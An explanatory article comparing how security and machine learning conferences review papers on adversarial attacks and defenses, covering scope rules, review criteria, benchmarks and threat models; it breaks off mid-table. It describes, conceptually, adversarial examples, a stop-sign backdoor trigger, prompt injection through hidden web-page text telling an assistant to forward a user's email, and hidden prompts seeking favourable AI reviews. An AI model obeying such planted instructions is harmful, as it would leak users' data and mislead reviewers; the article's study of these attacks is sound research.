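# How security and machine learning conferences review papers on adversarial attacks and defenses

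## Which conferences and papers are being compared?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how to stop them. A model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as sorting spam from ordinary email or answering questions in English. Two research communities work on this. One grew out of computer security, where researchers usually start by considering someone who wants to do harm. The other grew out of machine learning, where researchers usually start with a model and how well it performs. The two communities run separate conferences with separate rules, so anyone with a finished paper on attacks or defenses has to choose which community's conferences to submit it to.

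Computer scientists mostly publish their main work at conferences, whereas in biology or economics a conference talk is mostly a preview of a journal article. Researchers submit a complete paper, experts review it, and the conference rejects most submissions and publishes the rest in its proceedings. The usual explanation for this system is speed, because a conference has a set date and its reviewers must decide within months. Security and machine learning also have respected journals, but researchers tend to try the conferences first. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), the report of a 2022 seminar for both communities, includes a talk by Giovanni Apruzzese about a paper that top security conferences rejected four times before a journal published it.

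For *Flawed, but like democracy we don’t have a better system* (2022), Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who review for the leading security conferences. Three of them wanted to move to a journal model, which accepts every paper that meets the criteria and handles talks separately.

### The seven conferences

Four conferences make up the top tier in computer security, and few people in the field would dispute the list:

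- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), which dates from 1980 and which many still call "Oakland" after its first home
- the USENIX Security Symposium
- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS)
- the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS)

The three main machine learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

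All seven conferences cover much more than attacks on models. The machine learning conferences also cover subjects from optimisation theory to protein structure, and the security conferences also cover cryptography, web browsers and malware. Papers on all these subjects compete for reviewers' time. Soneji and colleagues report that the four security conferences received 3,039 submissions in total in 2020. In 2025, USENIX Security alone received 2,385, according to its program chairs, whom Doupé (2025) quotes in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*.

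### Attack papers and defense papers

An attack paper's main result is a way to make a model, or a system built on a model, fail, leak information or misbehave. A defense paper's main result is a method meant to prevent, detect or limit such attacks. Many papers do some of both. For example, one of the 265 papers that NDSS accepted for 2026 is about improving both "jailbreak" attacks, which get a language model to break its developer's rules, and the defenses against them.

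The classic attack alters an image. For example, an attacker might use a photo of a stop sign to fool a model that recognises traffic signs for a car. The attacker works out which tiny change to each pixel would push the model further towards a wrong answer, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. A person still sees a stop sign, but the model classifies the image as a speed limit sign. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A defense paper might propose adding altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to classify them properly.

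Other attackers tamper with a model's training data rather than the input to the finished model, which researchers call poisoning. In one kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, the attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit", to the training set. The model learns to connect the square with the label. It still works as well as before on ordinary signs, so its owner notices nothing in testing, but anyone with a yellow sticker can later make the car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Cruder kinds of poisoning make the model worse at everything. A defense could be a way to find and remove the suspicious photographs before training.

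Prompt injection is a newer kind of attack that arose with language models. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, where the page's owner has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest email to some address. The model receives the user's request and the page as one run of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had typed it. A defense might limit what the assistant can do after it reads untrusted text.

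Conference organisers have to deal with one kind of attack themselves, because an author can hide a line in a submission asking any language model for a favourable review. ICML forbids this and runs detectors on submissions, although it tolerates hidden prompts meant only to catch reviewers using a language model.

Some attacks only extract information. ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists model inversion (reconstructing sensitive data from a model) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) alongside the attacks above.

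### Five terms

A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Any claim that a system is secure is relative to one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2018 survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", give the example of network intrusion detection: an insider may have the detection model itself, while an eavesdropper has only recorded traffic. The system under attack is the same in both cases, but the insider is strictly the stronger attacker. (What exactly authors must put in a threat model is a matter on which the conferences differ.)

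An attacker with *white-box* access can see inside the model. In most papers this means seeing everything, including the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Papernot and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an attacker with any information about the model or its original training data. An attacker with *black-box* access knows nothing about the model's internals and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Even so, with enough outputs the attacker can often build a substitute model and find inputs that fool both the substitute and the original.

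*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within stated limits. For a model $h$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : h(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every allowed change } \delta \,\}.$$

For images, "allowed" often means that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. Researchers can rarely check every allowed change, so they usually run an attack and count how many images the model still classifies correctly. If a model gets 95 of 100 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 50 of those, the paper reports a robust accuracy of 45%. If somebody later finds an attack that makes the same model misclassify 80 of the 95, the figure falls to 15%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a defense look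 better than it is.

Hence the interest in the *adaptive attack*, which somebody designs against one particular defense, knowing how that defense works.

### One paper, two systems

If a team submits a paper on the web-page attack to a security conference, the program committee judges it. The committee is a named group of researchers from universities and companies, led by the program chairs. Soneji and colleagues counted 585 people who had served on these committees at the top security conferences between 2015 and 2019, 313 of them at least twice. The chairs first reject papers that break the rules or have no clear bearing on security, which is called desk rejection. Members then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the chairs match papers to reviewers. Typically three to five members review each paper, and reviewers and authors are not told each other's identities.

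Reviewing then runs in two rounds, which the NDSS call for 2027 describes most plainly. The first round picks out the papers that deserve more reviews and discussion. The others get an early rejection, with their reviews, about six weeks after the deadline. If the web-page paper survives, it gets more reviews, and the team may answer the reviewers in a rebuttal before they decide. NDSS also has a period when the team and reviewers can exchange messages directly. The committee then discusses the paper and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. USENIX also has an early-rejection date and a later rebuttal period.

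Who reviews a paper depends partly on chance. CCS now has tracks with separate committees, including one for the security and privacy of machine learning, but its organisers warn that any committee member may have to review any paper. They advise authors to write the abstract and introduction for a general security researcher. A committee member can also pass a paper to an outside reviewer, a practice that was common but contested when Soneji and colleagues did their interviews in 2019 and 2020. Reviewers have a heavy workload, and most papers are rejected. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by one reviewer, describes handling 20 papers over that conference's two cycles, of which two were accepted.

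Had the team chosen NeurIPS (2026) instead, they would have uploaded the paper to OpenReview, a website that holds the submission, the reviews and the whole discussion. There is a ladder of roles:

| Role at NeurIPS | Main task |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reviews and scores the papers assigned to them, then discusses them with the authors |
| Area chair | Recruits and prods reviewers, leads the discussion, recommends a decision |
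| Senior area chair | Oversees about ten area chairs and keeps their decisions consistent |
| Program chairs | Run the whole process and discuss all proposed decisions |

The security process that Soneji and colleagues describe has no exact counterpart to the area chair. Before the authors reply to the reviews, the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short judgment that draws on the reviews and states what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. After the authors post their replies, the reviewers and area chair question them further, then confer without them. There is no early rejection round as at NDSS, so authors who learn from the meta-review that their paper is likely to be rejected can still argue their case. An area chair can overrule unanimous reviewers, but only with an explanation as thorough as a full review. Reviewers at NeurIPS may not hand their work to a junior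 colleague.

The other two machine learning conferences have similar review processes. ICML allows three turns of discussion after the reviews (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up), each up to 5,000 characters. ICLR released its 2026 reviews on November 11, 2025 and left the discussion open until December 3.

The conferences differ in how much of their reviewing they make public. ICLR publishes the reviews of accepted and rejected papers alike. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers if their authors opt in. The security conferences keep their reviews private, with S&P as a partial exception. Under its 2027 call (IEEE S&P, *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*), each accepted paper carries a meta-review of under 500 words that gives the committee's reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns. Outsiders can therefore read what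 machine learning reviewers wrote about an attack paper, but the evidence on security reviewers comes mostly from interviews, recollections and the published rules.

### How two communities came to one subject

Security researchers were the first to study attacks on machine learning, because their systems were already under attack. Spam filters that learn from examples were common by the early 2000s, and spammers responded by misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones. Malware writers had the same reason to disguise their files from detectors trained to recognize malware. If a detector keeps learning while in use, an attacker can also feed it crafted inputs that slowly shift what it treats as normal. Papernot and colleagues note that people had observed such attacks in spam and network intrusion. Through the 2000s the subject was fairly small, and the attackers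 had obvious motives.

Research on adversarial attacks grew with deep learning. In 2013 Battista Biggio and co-authors published a paper at a European machine learning conference on evading trained classifiers, testing their method on malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. At ICLR the next year, Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that the neural networks then winning image-recognition contests would misclassify pictures after changes too small to see. This disturbed machine learning researchers regardless of whether criminals would ever exploit it, because it suggested that the networks did not recognise objects in the way people had assumed. Many later papers studied that puzzle. They often used the attacker only as a mathematical way to define the worst case, so a security reviewer would not find a realistic attacker in them.

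In 2018, Papernot and colleagues described research in this area as fragmented across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no common vocabulary. At the 2022 seminar, Biggio and colleagues still saw no comprehensive theory of how to make machine learning secure.

Many of the same people work on both sides, though, so any differences between the two are only tendencies. Nicolas Papernot, the survey's first author, is a program co-chair of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and has published at both ICLR and S&P. Apruzzese, Kathrin Grosse and Fabio Pierazzi, who all spoke at the 2022 seminar, are on his committee. Nicholas Carlini, one of the seminar's organisers, co-wrote two of the best-known papers on broken defenses, which both appeared at machine learning conferences, ICML in 2018 and NeurIPS in 2020. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS recommends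 the survey by Papernot and colleagues, published at a security conference, as its further reading on security.

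## What counts as in scope, and as a contribution?

The organisers of a security conference may reject a paper about attacking or defending a model as out of scope before anyone judges whether its results hold. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, a paper about a model is more or less on topic by definition, so their guidance to reviewers is nearly all about quality.

### Scope rules at the security conferences

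USENIX has the most detailed rules. Its separate instructions for machine learning papers describe the 2027 symposium as a "systems security venue", which roughly means a venue for research on the security of computer systems that people actually run. The chairs desk-reject machine learning papers that do not matter to researchers who study such systems.

Much of the page explains which topic heading a paper belongs under. Papers that use machine learning as a tool for a security task must be submitted under the heading for that task. USENIX gives examples from its own recent programmes: a paper on detecting phishing websites with language models belongs under web security, and a paper on using them to test systems for weaknesses belongs under systems security. Even some attacks on models belong under other headings. A paper on fooling a phishing detector should go under web security, because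 the detector's purpose is to stop phishing. The heading for the security of machine learning is for weaknesses specific to systems built on models, such as prompt injection.

USENIX also requires an adversary. If a car's sign-reading model fails in fog, a training method that fixes this would be useful, and any of the machine learning conferences might take the paper, but it is out of scope at USENIX because nobody caused the fog to attack the model. The paper would be in scope if the failure came from a sticker that somebody designed to cause it. ACM CCS likewise excludes work on robustness to natural noise if it has no clear security implications.

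Fog and stickers are easy to classify, but many papers use an attacker only to define the worst case, and these are harder. The same training method and experiments could appear in a paper about reliability or one about security. The classification depends largely on whether the authors can describe a believable attacker, and both USENIX and CCS require them to try.

A week before its 2026 deadlines, CCS required authors to submit a statement of about 200 words on why their chosen track suited the paper. They could not change the statement afterwards, and a paper with an empty or "dubious" one would be desk-rejected. Authors who chose the track on the security and privacy of machine learning also had to explain why they had not chosen another track, such as web security.

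That track excludes "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". For example, someone might type two hundred requests into a chatbot, find eleven that get it to explain how to pick a lock, and write up the eleven. Each reveals a real failure that the developer may well want to know about, but a reader learns little about why the requests worked or whether other chatbots would fail in the same way. CCS prefers attack patterns that carry over from one model to another, a systematic account of a problem, or a defense with a clear justification. The post *Reviewing at S&P 2026* describes a similar weakness in papers it calls "tech writeups". Many took months of careful work, but their authors had not settled what they were claiming or why they had chosen those targets.

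Purely theoretical work can also be out of scope at security conferences, and this is probably where their written policies differ most from those of machine learning conferences. An example of such work is a proof that every classifier of a certain kind must have adversarial examples, however it is trained. CCS rejects purely theoretical machine learning work that offers no actionable security insight. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy wants a convincing case that a theoretical result matters in practice, and NDSS lists mathematical proof without implementation or evaluation among its "topic concerns". NeurIPS has a category for theoretical papers and tells reviewers not to penalise them for a lack of experiments.

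NDSS also lists as a topic concern any contribution "primarily in another field", with AI and machine learning as examples. A sub-committee looks at doubtful papers and may reject them without review. The same call invites work on the security of systems based on machine learning and large language models. These statements are compatible, but authors have to guess what counts as "primarily". A paper about a web page that tricks an assistant into forwarding somebody's email should be in scope, since the attack involves a network, an application and a victim. A paper on a new training method that raises robust accuracy on small photographs from 60% to 62% seems much more likely to be ruled out of scope.

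AsiaCCS, a smaller conference than the four compared here, goes further in its 2027 call and discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning, though it also has an AI Security track. Hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain this, because one of the track's three chairs, Jinyuan Jia, and one of the two program chairs, Neil Gong, co-wrote the prompt injection paper that USENIX uses as its example of work on the security of machine learning.

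It is hard to tell how often these rules lead to rejection. USENIX Security rejected 14.7% of its 2025 submissions for breaking its submission policies, according to the chairs' message that Doupé quotes, but that figure covers every kind of breach. Interviews by Soneji and colleagues show some of the reasoning behind scope rules. Two of their 21 reviewers said that a paper from outside the conference's core subjects has almost certainly been sent to the wrong place. One of the two added that if no committee member can review a paper meaningfully, the conference is probably not the right audience. This argument is sensible but slightly circular, since a committee with few machine learning specialists will find few machine learning papers that it can review. Only two of the 21 named machine learning or AI security as a research interest, though the interviews are more than six years old and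 committees may look different now.

### What the review forms cover

ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on four dimensions. *Soundness* is whether the evidence supports the claims, so for a defense paper it includes whether the authors attacked their own defense hard enough to justify the robust accuracy they report. *Presentation* covers the writing and how well the authors place their work among earlier papers. *Significance* covers whether the problem matters and whether others are likely to build on the result. *Originality* covers what is new. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest paper can still be entirely sound, and an exciting idea has to meet the same technical standard as any other.

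Reviewers then give an overall score from 1 to 6. ICML asks them to use the two middle scores, weak reject and weak accept, sparingly. A 5 requires high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several. Weak evaluation is one reason to give a 2. No item on the form concerns an attacker. A reviewer who thinks nobody could carry out a paper's attack can say so under soundness or significance, but another reviewer can complete the form without considering the question.

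At NeurIPS the criteria are quality, clarity, significance and originality, and authors choose one of five contribution types that tell reviewers how to interpret them:

- *General*, for most papers
- *Theory*, for proofs and mathematical analysis
- *Use-Inspired*, for work on a specific real-world application
- *Concept & Feasibility*, for a very new idea too large to validate in one paper
- *Negative Results*, for work that explains why something fails

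Neither authors nor reviewers can change the choice later. Use-Inspired comes closest to what a security committee looks for. The need has to come from people outside the NeurIPS community, and the authors should compare their method with the non-machine-learning methods those people commonly use. A defense for a bank's fraud detector would fit if banks have the problem it addresses. Most adversarial papers presumably go under General, where neither expectation applies.

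ICLR (2026) gives reviewers four questions instead of four scales: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is.

Side by side, the stated criteria look surprisingly similar:

| Conference | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Originality, relevance, scientific rigour, correctness, clarity |
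| ACM CCS 2026 | Practical importance, novelty, quality of execution, presentation |
| ICML 2026 | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Quality, clarity, significance, originality |
| ICLR 2026 | Problem, motivation, support for the claims, significance |

The security conferences add relevance or practical importance. Otherwise an author could shuffle the rows and few researchers would notice.

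### Do machine learning reviewers care more about novelty?

The written rules do not support the idea that machine learning conferences want novelty more than security conferences do, although researchers often say that machine learning reviewers want novelty and better benchmark numbers and that security reviewers want a realistic attack. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers, in almost the same words, that originality does not necessarily require an entirely new method, and both add that new insight into existing methods is "equally valuable". CCS includes novelty in its criteria without any such qualification, and USENIX lists originality first.

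What reviewers do can differ from the written rules. ICLR gives its reviewers two sample reviews, and the one that leans towards acceptance spends a paragraph on whether two of the paper's theorems are new. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and 2025, and uses a language model to sort reviewers' comments into categories. Reviewers tended to praise highly rated papers for novelty and sound methods, and their usual complaints about low-rated papers concerned writing, experiments and methods.

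One reading is that novelty helps good papers more than its absence hurts bad ones. But reviewers who already like a paper may call it novel to justify their score, so the praise could result from the rating as much as cause it. The papers also cover all of machine learning, of which attacks and defenses are a small part.

*Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (2025) studied 182 ICLR 2025 submissions with annotated reviewer judgments of novelty. It found that human reviewers independently check a submission's claims of novelty and judge them in context. It also introduced a language-model system to reproduce these judgments by comparing each submission with related work. The system agreed with the reviewers' conclusions about 75% of the time, so novelty judgments are partly predictable from the literature. Some of the remaining disagreement presumably reflects reviewers' taste.

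Organisers of both security and machine learning conferences seem to have encountered reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without explaining why. ICLR 2025 tried a tool that commented on reviewers' drafts. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), its designers instructed it to ask any reviewer who claimed a lack of novelty for reasons and for references to similar work. In one of their examples, a reviewer finds the novelty limited "considering the ICLR standards", and the suggested reply is to ask what those standards are. NDSS also wants reviewers to cite earlier work when they question a paper's novelty.

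A paper's reception also depends a good deal on which reviewers it gets. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used language models to list the distinct problems each ICLR reviewer raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Reviews for ICLR 2026 raised about 7.2 problems each, but two reviews of the same paper shared only 0.61 on average. For ICLR 2027, the average rose to 1.10, and the overlap as a share of the shorter list rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Part of the rise is associated with reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited, since two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones. Gusev also cites an earlier finding that reviews written with the help of language models mention originality less. Machine learning reviews may therefore be giving less weight to novelty for reasons unrelated to any conference's rules.

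Soneji and colleagues asked 21 security reviewers which criteria they use. Nineteen mentioned novelty in some form, nine mentioned correctness, seven a self-contained evaluation, and six good writing. Only three mentioned practicality, even though the security community is supposed to specialize in it.

Because the question was open-ended, these counts reflect only what came to mind. The twelve people who did not mention correctness would be unlikely to accept a paper they knew to be wrong. The interviewers also defined novelty broadly to include a new problem, a new solution, an advance over earlier work or simply a surprise. One reviewer equated novelty with how interesting the paper was, and another called it "definitely subjective".

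The interviews indicate that security reviewers care about novelty. Five of them said they lower their expectations, sometimes including those about novelty, when they review for less prestigious conferences, but keep the same standard of correctness. If this is typical, novelty is a large part of what distinguishes top security conferences from others.

The interviewees found it easier to explain rejection than acceptance. They named 16 criteria for judging a paper but 52 "red flags" that could get a paper rejected, including incremental work, over-claiming, a missing attack model and poor fit with the conference. One interviewee said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject.

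The evidence so far suggests that the security and machine learning communities both care a lot about novelty, and that neither can define it exactly. Interviews with 21 people and a statistical study of ICLR reviews cannot show which community cares more. That would require asking both the same questions or obtaining the security conferences' private reviews.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

The other half of the common claim is about benchmark gains. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods, and a leaderboard ranks the methods by score. ICLR tells reviewers that failure to reach state-of-the-art results, meaning the best so far, is not in itself grounds for rejection. Authors who claim an improvement still have to demonstrate it. They may not feel reassured by ICLR's sample review that leans towards rejection. Its main points are weak justification, unclear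 experiments and an unproven problem, but the supporting complaints include that an older method did better on one of the test games.

Security reviewers want comparisons as well. The red flags in the interviews include using the wrong benchmark and not comparing against competing solutions. One interviewee complained that authors frequently ignore the state of the art and present only their own attack or countermeasure. Another said there are no established benchmarks for security papers. Research on adversarial examples does have them, and its best-known leaderboard shows both what a shared benchmark adds and how it can mislead.

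Francesco Croce and co-authors launched RobustBench in 2020. Until then, researchers had mostly chosen their own attacks and settings to test their defenses, so if one paper reported a robust accuracy of 60% and another 55%, the difference might be due more to the attacks than to the defenses. RobustBench standardizes the conditions. Its best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Defenses are tested with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes in the image, and the fourth uses only its outputs.

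A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks. If $\delta_i^{(a)}$ is the change that attack $a$ finds for image $x_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : h(x_i+\delta_i^{(a)})=y_i \ \text{ for } a=1,2,3,4 \,\}.$$

For example, suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and four attacks fool it on 20, 22, 18 and 9 of those 90. If the attacks succeed on partly different images, the number of images on which at least one succeeds may be higher than 22, say 27. The model then scores 63%, whereas the strongest attack alone would have given 68%. An author can no longer raise the score by choosing a weak attack.

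Like any measured robust accuracy, the score is still only an upper bound. AutoAttack is public and does not adapt to the model, so a defense can score well by hindering its four attacks in particular. RobustBench deals with some of this by excluding models that behave randomly, have mostly zero gradients or run their own optimisation for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. This rule makes the ranking more trustworthy but leaves out whole families of defenses. The maintainers also accept stronger attacks from outsiders, and list the new figure when an attack lowers a model's score.

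Small differences on a leaderboard deserve little weight. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy of around 70%, the chance selection of images alone gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.46\%.$$

Two models tested on the same images share part of that error, so the comparison between them is usually somewhat more reliable, but a lead of a third of a point means very little. It is also unclear whether anyone attacks this way. A person who wants a car to misread a sign has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 steps of its original value, and would more likely use a large, visible sticker. A high position on RobustBench is good evidence that a training method works for a precisely defined mathematical problem, but at a security conference the authors would also have to show that someone faces that problem in practice.

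Benchmarks for language models have a similar but less clear-cut problem. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors released in 2024, tests assistants that read email, make bank transfers and book trips when the data they read contains hidden instructions. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The benchmark measures how often the assistant completes the user's task and how often the attacker succeeds, so a defense cannot score well by making the assistant refuse everything. Its creators designed it so that other researchers could add new attacks.

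If a paper tests its defense only against the built-in attacks, a low attack success rate shows only that the defense stops those particular texts. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and a competent attacker would do better by learning from the failures. The success rate also depends on the underlying model. If one paper tests its defense on an older assistant and another uses a newer one that already ignores most hidden instructions, the second may report a lower success rate even if its defense has no effect.

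NeurIPS has written some of these worries into the rules for its separate evaluations and datasets track. It asks reviewers of benchmark papers whether the authors have dealt with saturation, where the leading methods all score so well that the benchmark no longer tells them apart, and with overfitting, where researchers tune methods to the test instead of the problem. The guidelines also say that "beating a baseline is not required". Benchmark papers appear at security conferences too. The prompt injection paper that USENIX uses as an example is *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*.

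### Where does a paper that breaks defenses fit?

Some of the most useful papers in this field show that other people's published defenses do not work. These papers offer no new defense and no attack on a product, so they fit slightly awkwardly under most of the rules above.

The obvious place at NeurIPS for a paper that breaks a defense is the Negative Results type. Reviewers should expect the paper to analyze why an experiment went badly, through careful experiments, proofs or both, and not just report that it did. The result must change how the community approaches an important question, so breaking a defense that few people would want does not count. It must also be surprising, which NeurIPS explains as running "counter to a popularly held understanding". NeurIPS's example of a result that fails this requirement is that a straight line cannot separate two classes whose boundary is curved,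 which is correct and important but which everybody already knows.

The demand for surprise is an obstacle for papers that break defenses. Researchers have been breaking published defenses for about a decade, and an experienced reader may well assume that a new one will fail once somebody attacks it properly. A paper that confirms this could be correct and important but unsurprising. It would have a better case if it broke something that people had special reason to trust, or showed that a dozen defenses with apparently different designs all failed for the same reason.

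Authors might do better to avoid the Negative Results category at NeurIPS, which sets a high bar for significance and originality. The General category sets an ordinary bar and already counts "important properties of existing methods" as original. The advantage of Negative Results is an assurance that authors need not propose a remedy. Authors could also submit to the evaluations and datasets track, which has a contribution type for auditing and stress-testing evaluations and counts exposing failure modes as original work.

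The security conferences have no category for negative results, but three of the four accept systematization of knowledge papers (SoKs), which examine and organise a whole area of research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy welcomes SoKs that "challenge long-held beliefs" with compelling evidence, and judges them on their treatment of existing work, not on new results. NDSS allows SoKs to include new experiments that replicate and compare earlier solutions. USENIX accepts SoKs too, but it has dropped replication submissions for 2027. CCS does not accept SoKs, so a paper that breaks several defenses would have to be submitted there as an ordinary attack paper and meet the demand for generality, which is difficult when each attack exploits the quirks of one defense. A strict reader might even see ten defenses broken in ten unrelated ways as a collection of trial-and-error probes.

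In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a more radical answer, a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences. They observe that reviewers miss things. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year, and reviewers have only weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw can take much longer. Flawed papers sometimes even win prizes. An ICML 2022 award went to a paper on protecting privacy by condensing a dataset, and Carlini and co-authors replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. Machine learning conferences have no journal-style editor who can attach a correction or force a retraction.

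Critics therefore write blog posts, argue on social media or leave public comments on OpenReview, where few readers of the original paper see them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique that has about 2% as many citations as the famous paper on adversarial examples it criticizes. They argue that critiques are also hard to get through ordinary review because reviewers either do not care about the earlier work or have a connection to it.

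In the track Schaeffer and colleagues propose, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential its target is. The original authors would have a chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticises. Besides failed replications, the proposal covers claims that are too vague to test and experiments that may reproduce perfectly but still not support the authors' conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that the designers of InstaHide, a scheme for hiding private training data, called it private without defining the word, so strictly speaking nobody could break it.

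One of several objections that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss is that the main tracks already publish important critiques. Adversarial machine learning is the best example, since Carlini's two well-known papers on broken defenses were both accepted. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time than others. That may be true, but they acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes, and the accepted papers don't show how many good critiques reviewers rejected. Someone could count those rejections in ICLR's public reviews.

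Another worry is that the track would attract nit-picking and feuds. The proposed criteria and the right of reply should help, but rewarding critiques of influential papers also gives people a reason to target famous researchers. Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a team that declared one defense not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. This happened in research on adversarial examples, even though attacks on models ought to be easier to verify than most criticism, because anyone who has the model and the altered image can check whether the image fools the model.

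A separate track might also become a second-class one. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the organisers set up in 2021 because the main track gave too little incentive for that work. It has since become the evaluations and datasets track and has a category for stress-testing, so NeurIPS now provides part of what they wanted. There are also smaller outlets. The *reviewer guidelines* of a 2026 workshop on the failings of large language models call for new insights into negative results but, unlike NeurIPS, don't require surprise. Linking a critique to the paper it targets is still only a proposal, so someone who looks up a defense in the proceedings may not learn that another team broke it a year later.

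## How precisely must a paper describe its attacker?

USENIX and ACM CCS require nearly the same four things in the threat model of a paper on machine learning security: the envisioned attacker, the threat surfaces, the generality of the attack, and its practicality. The attack on an email assistant through a web page illustrates each one.

The attacker owns the web page and wants copies of somebody's email. The attacker can put any text on the page but cannot see the user's request or the model's parameters.

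The *threat surfaces* are the parts of the system that the attacker can reach. Both conferences say these include more than the machine learning algorithm. Here they include the tool that sends email and the program that fetches the page and turns it into plain text. If that program drops white text on a white background, the attack fails before the model receives anything.

*Generality* is how far the attack extends beyond the case the authors tested. USENIX does not define the word, but CCS gives the example of an attack that works across model architectures or families. Our authors would probably test the attack on assistants from several developers and with several user requests.

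Neither conference defines *practicality*. It most naturally means that the attacker could get the necessary access and would find it worth the money and effort. CCS also requires that the attack could plausibly happen outside the laboratory, and rules out "unrealistic assumptions or unlikely scenarios".

USENIX writes that papers "should" provide all this and CCS that they "must", though CCS lets authors argue in their track statement that their paper needs no threat model. CCS also wants the evaluation linked to the threat model and to the scenario that motivates the paper. For example, if a paper describes an attacker who controls a web page, its experiments need to hide the attacker's instructions in web pages. Pasting the same instructions into the chat box would instead test an attacker who can already type as the user.

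### What do the machine learning conferences ask?

NeurIPS and ICML do not ask for a threat model in their review forms or reviewer guidelines, and none of the four questions ICLR asks reviewers is about an attacker. Authors therefore cannot look up in advance what they have to specify about the attacker.

The closest ICML and NeurIPS come to a rule on describing attackers is their guidance on assumptions. ICML asks whether proofs rest on reasonable assumptions. For theory papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". A theorist can therefore defend an unrealistic attacker by showing that other papers assume the same one, which would be a weak defense at CCS. NeurIPS is closer to the security conferences in its Use-Inspired category, which rules out artificial use cases, but authors choose whether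 to submit under that category.

### The norm-bounded attacker

Machine learning papers do usually describe an attacker, often in one line of mathematics. The attacker receives an input $x$ with correct label $y$, adds a change $\delta$, and tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. When $p=2$, the norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. When $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any single number in the image.

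The CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can change each number by up to 8 on the original scale, so 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. That gives 17 options for most values and about $17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}$ possible changes to the whole image, too many for anyone to try them all.

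The attacker uses the gradient instead. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the $i$-th number, then for small changes

$$L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i\le\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|,$$

and the attacker reaches the upper limit by moving every number 8 steps in whichever direction increases the loss. Suppose the average size of $g_i$ is 0.05. The loss then rises by about $\tfrac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.05\approx 4.8$. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. A model that was 95% sure of the correct label starts with a loss of 0.05, and a loss of about 4.9 means that it now gives that label a probability below 1%. The straight-line approximation is crude, so real attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, but the example shows how thousands of barely visible changes can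 add up.

Compared with the four parts that the security conferences require, the formula is quite incomplete:

| Required part | Settled by the formula | Left open |
|---|---|---|
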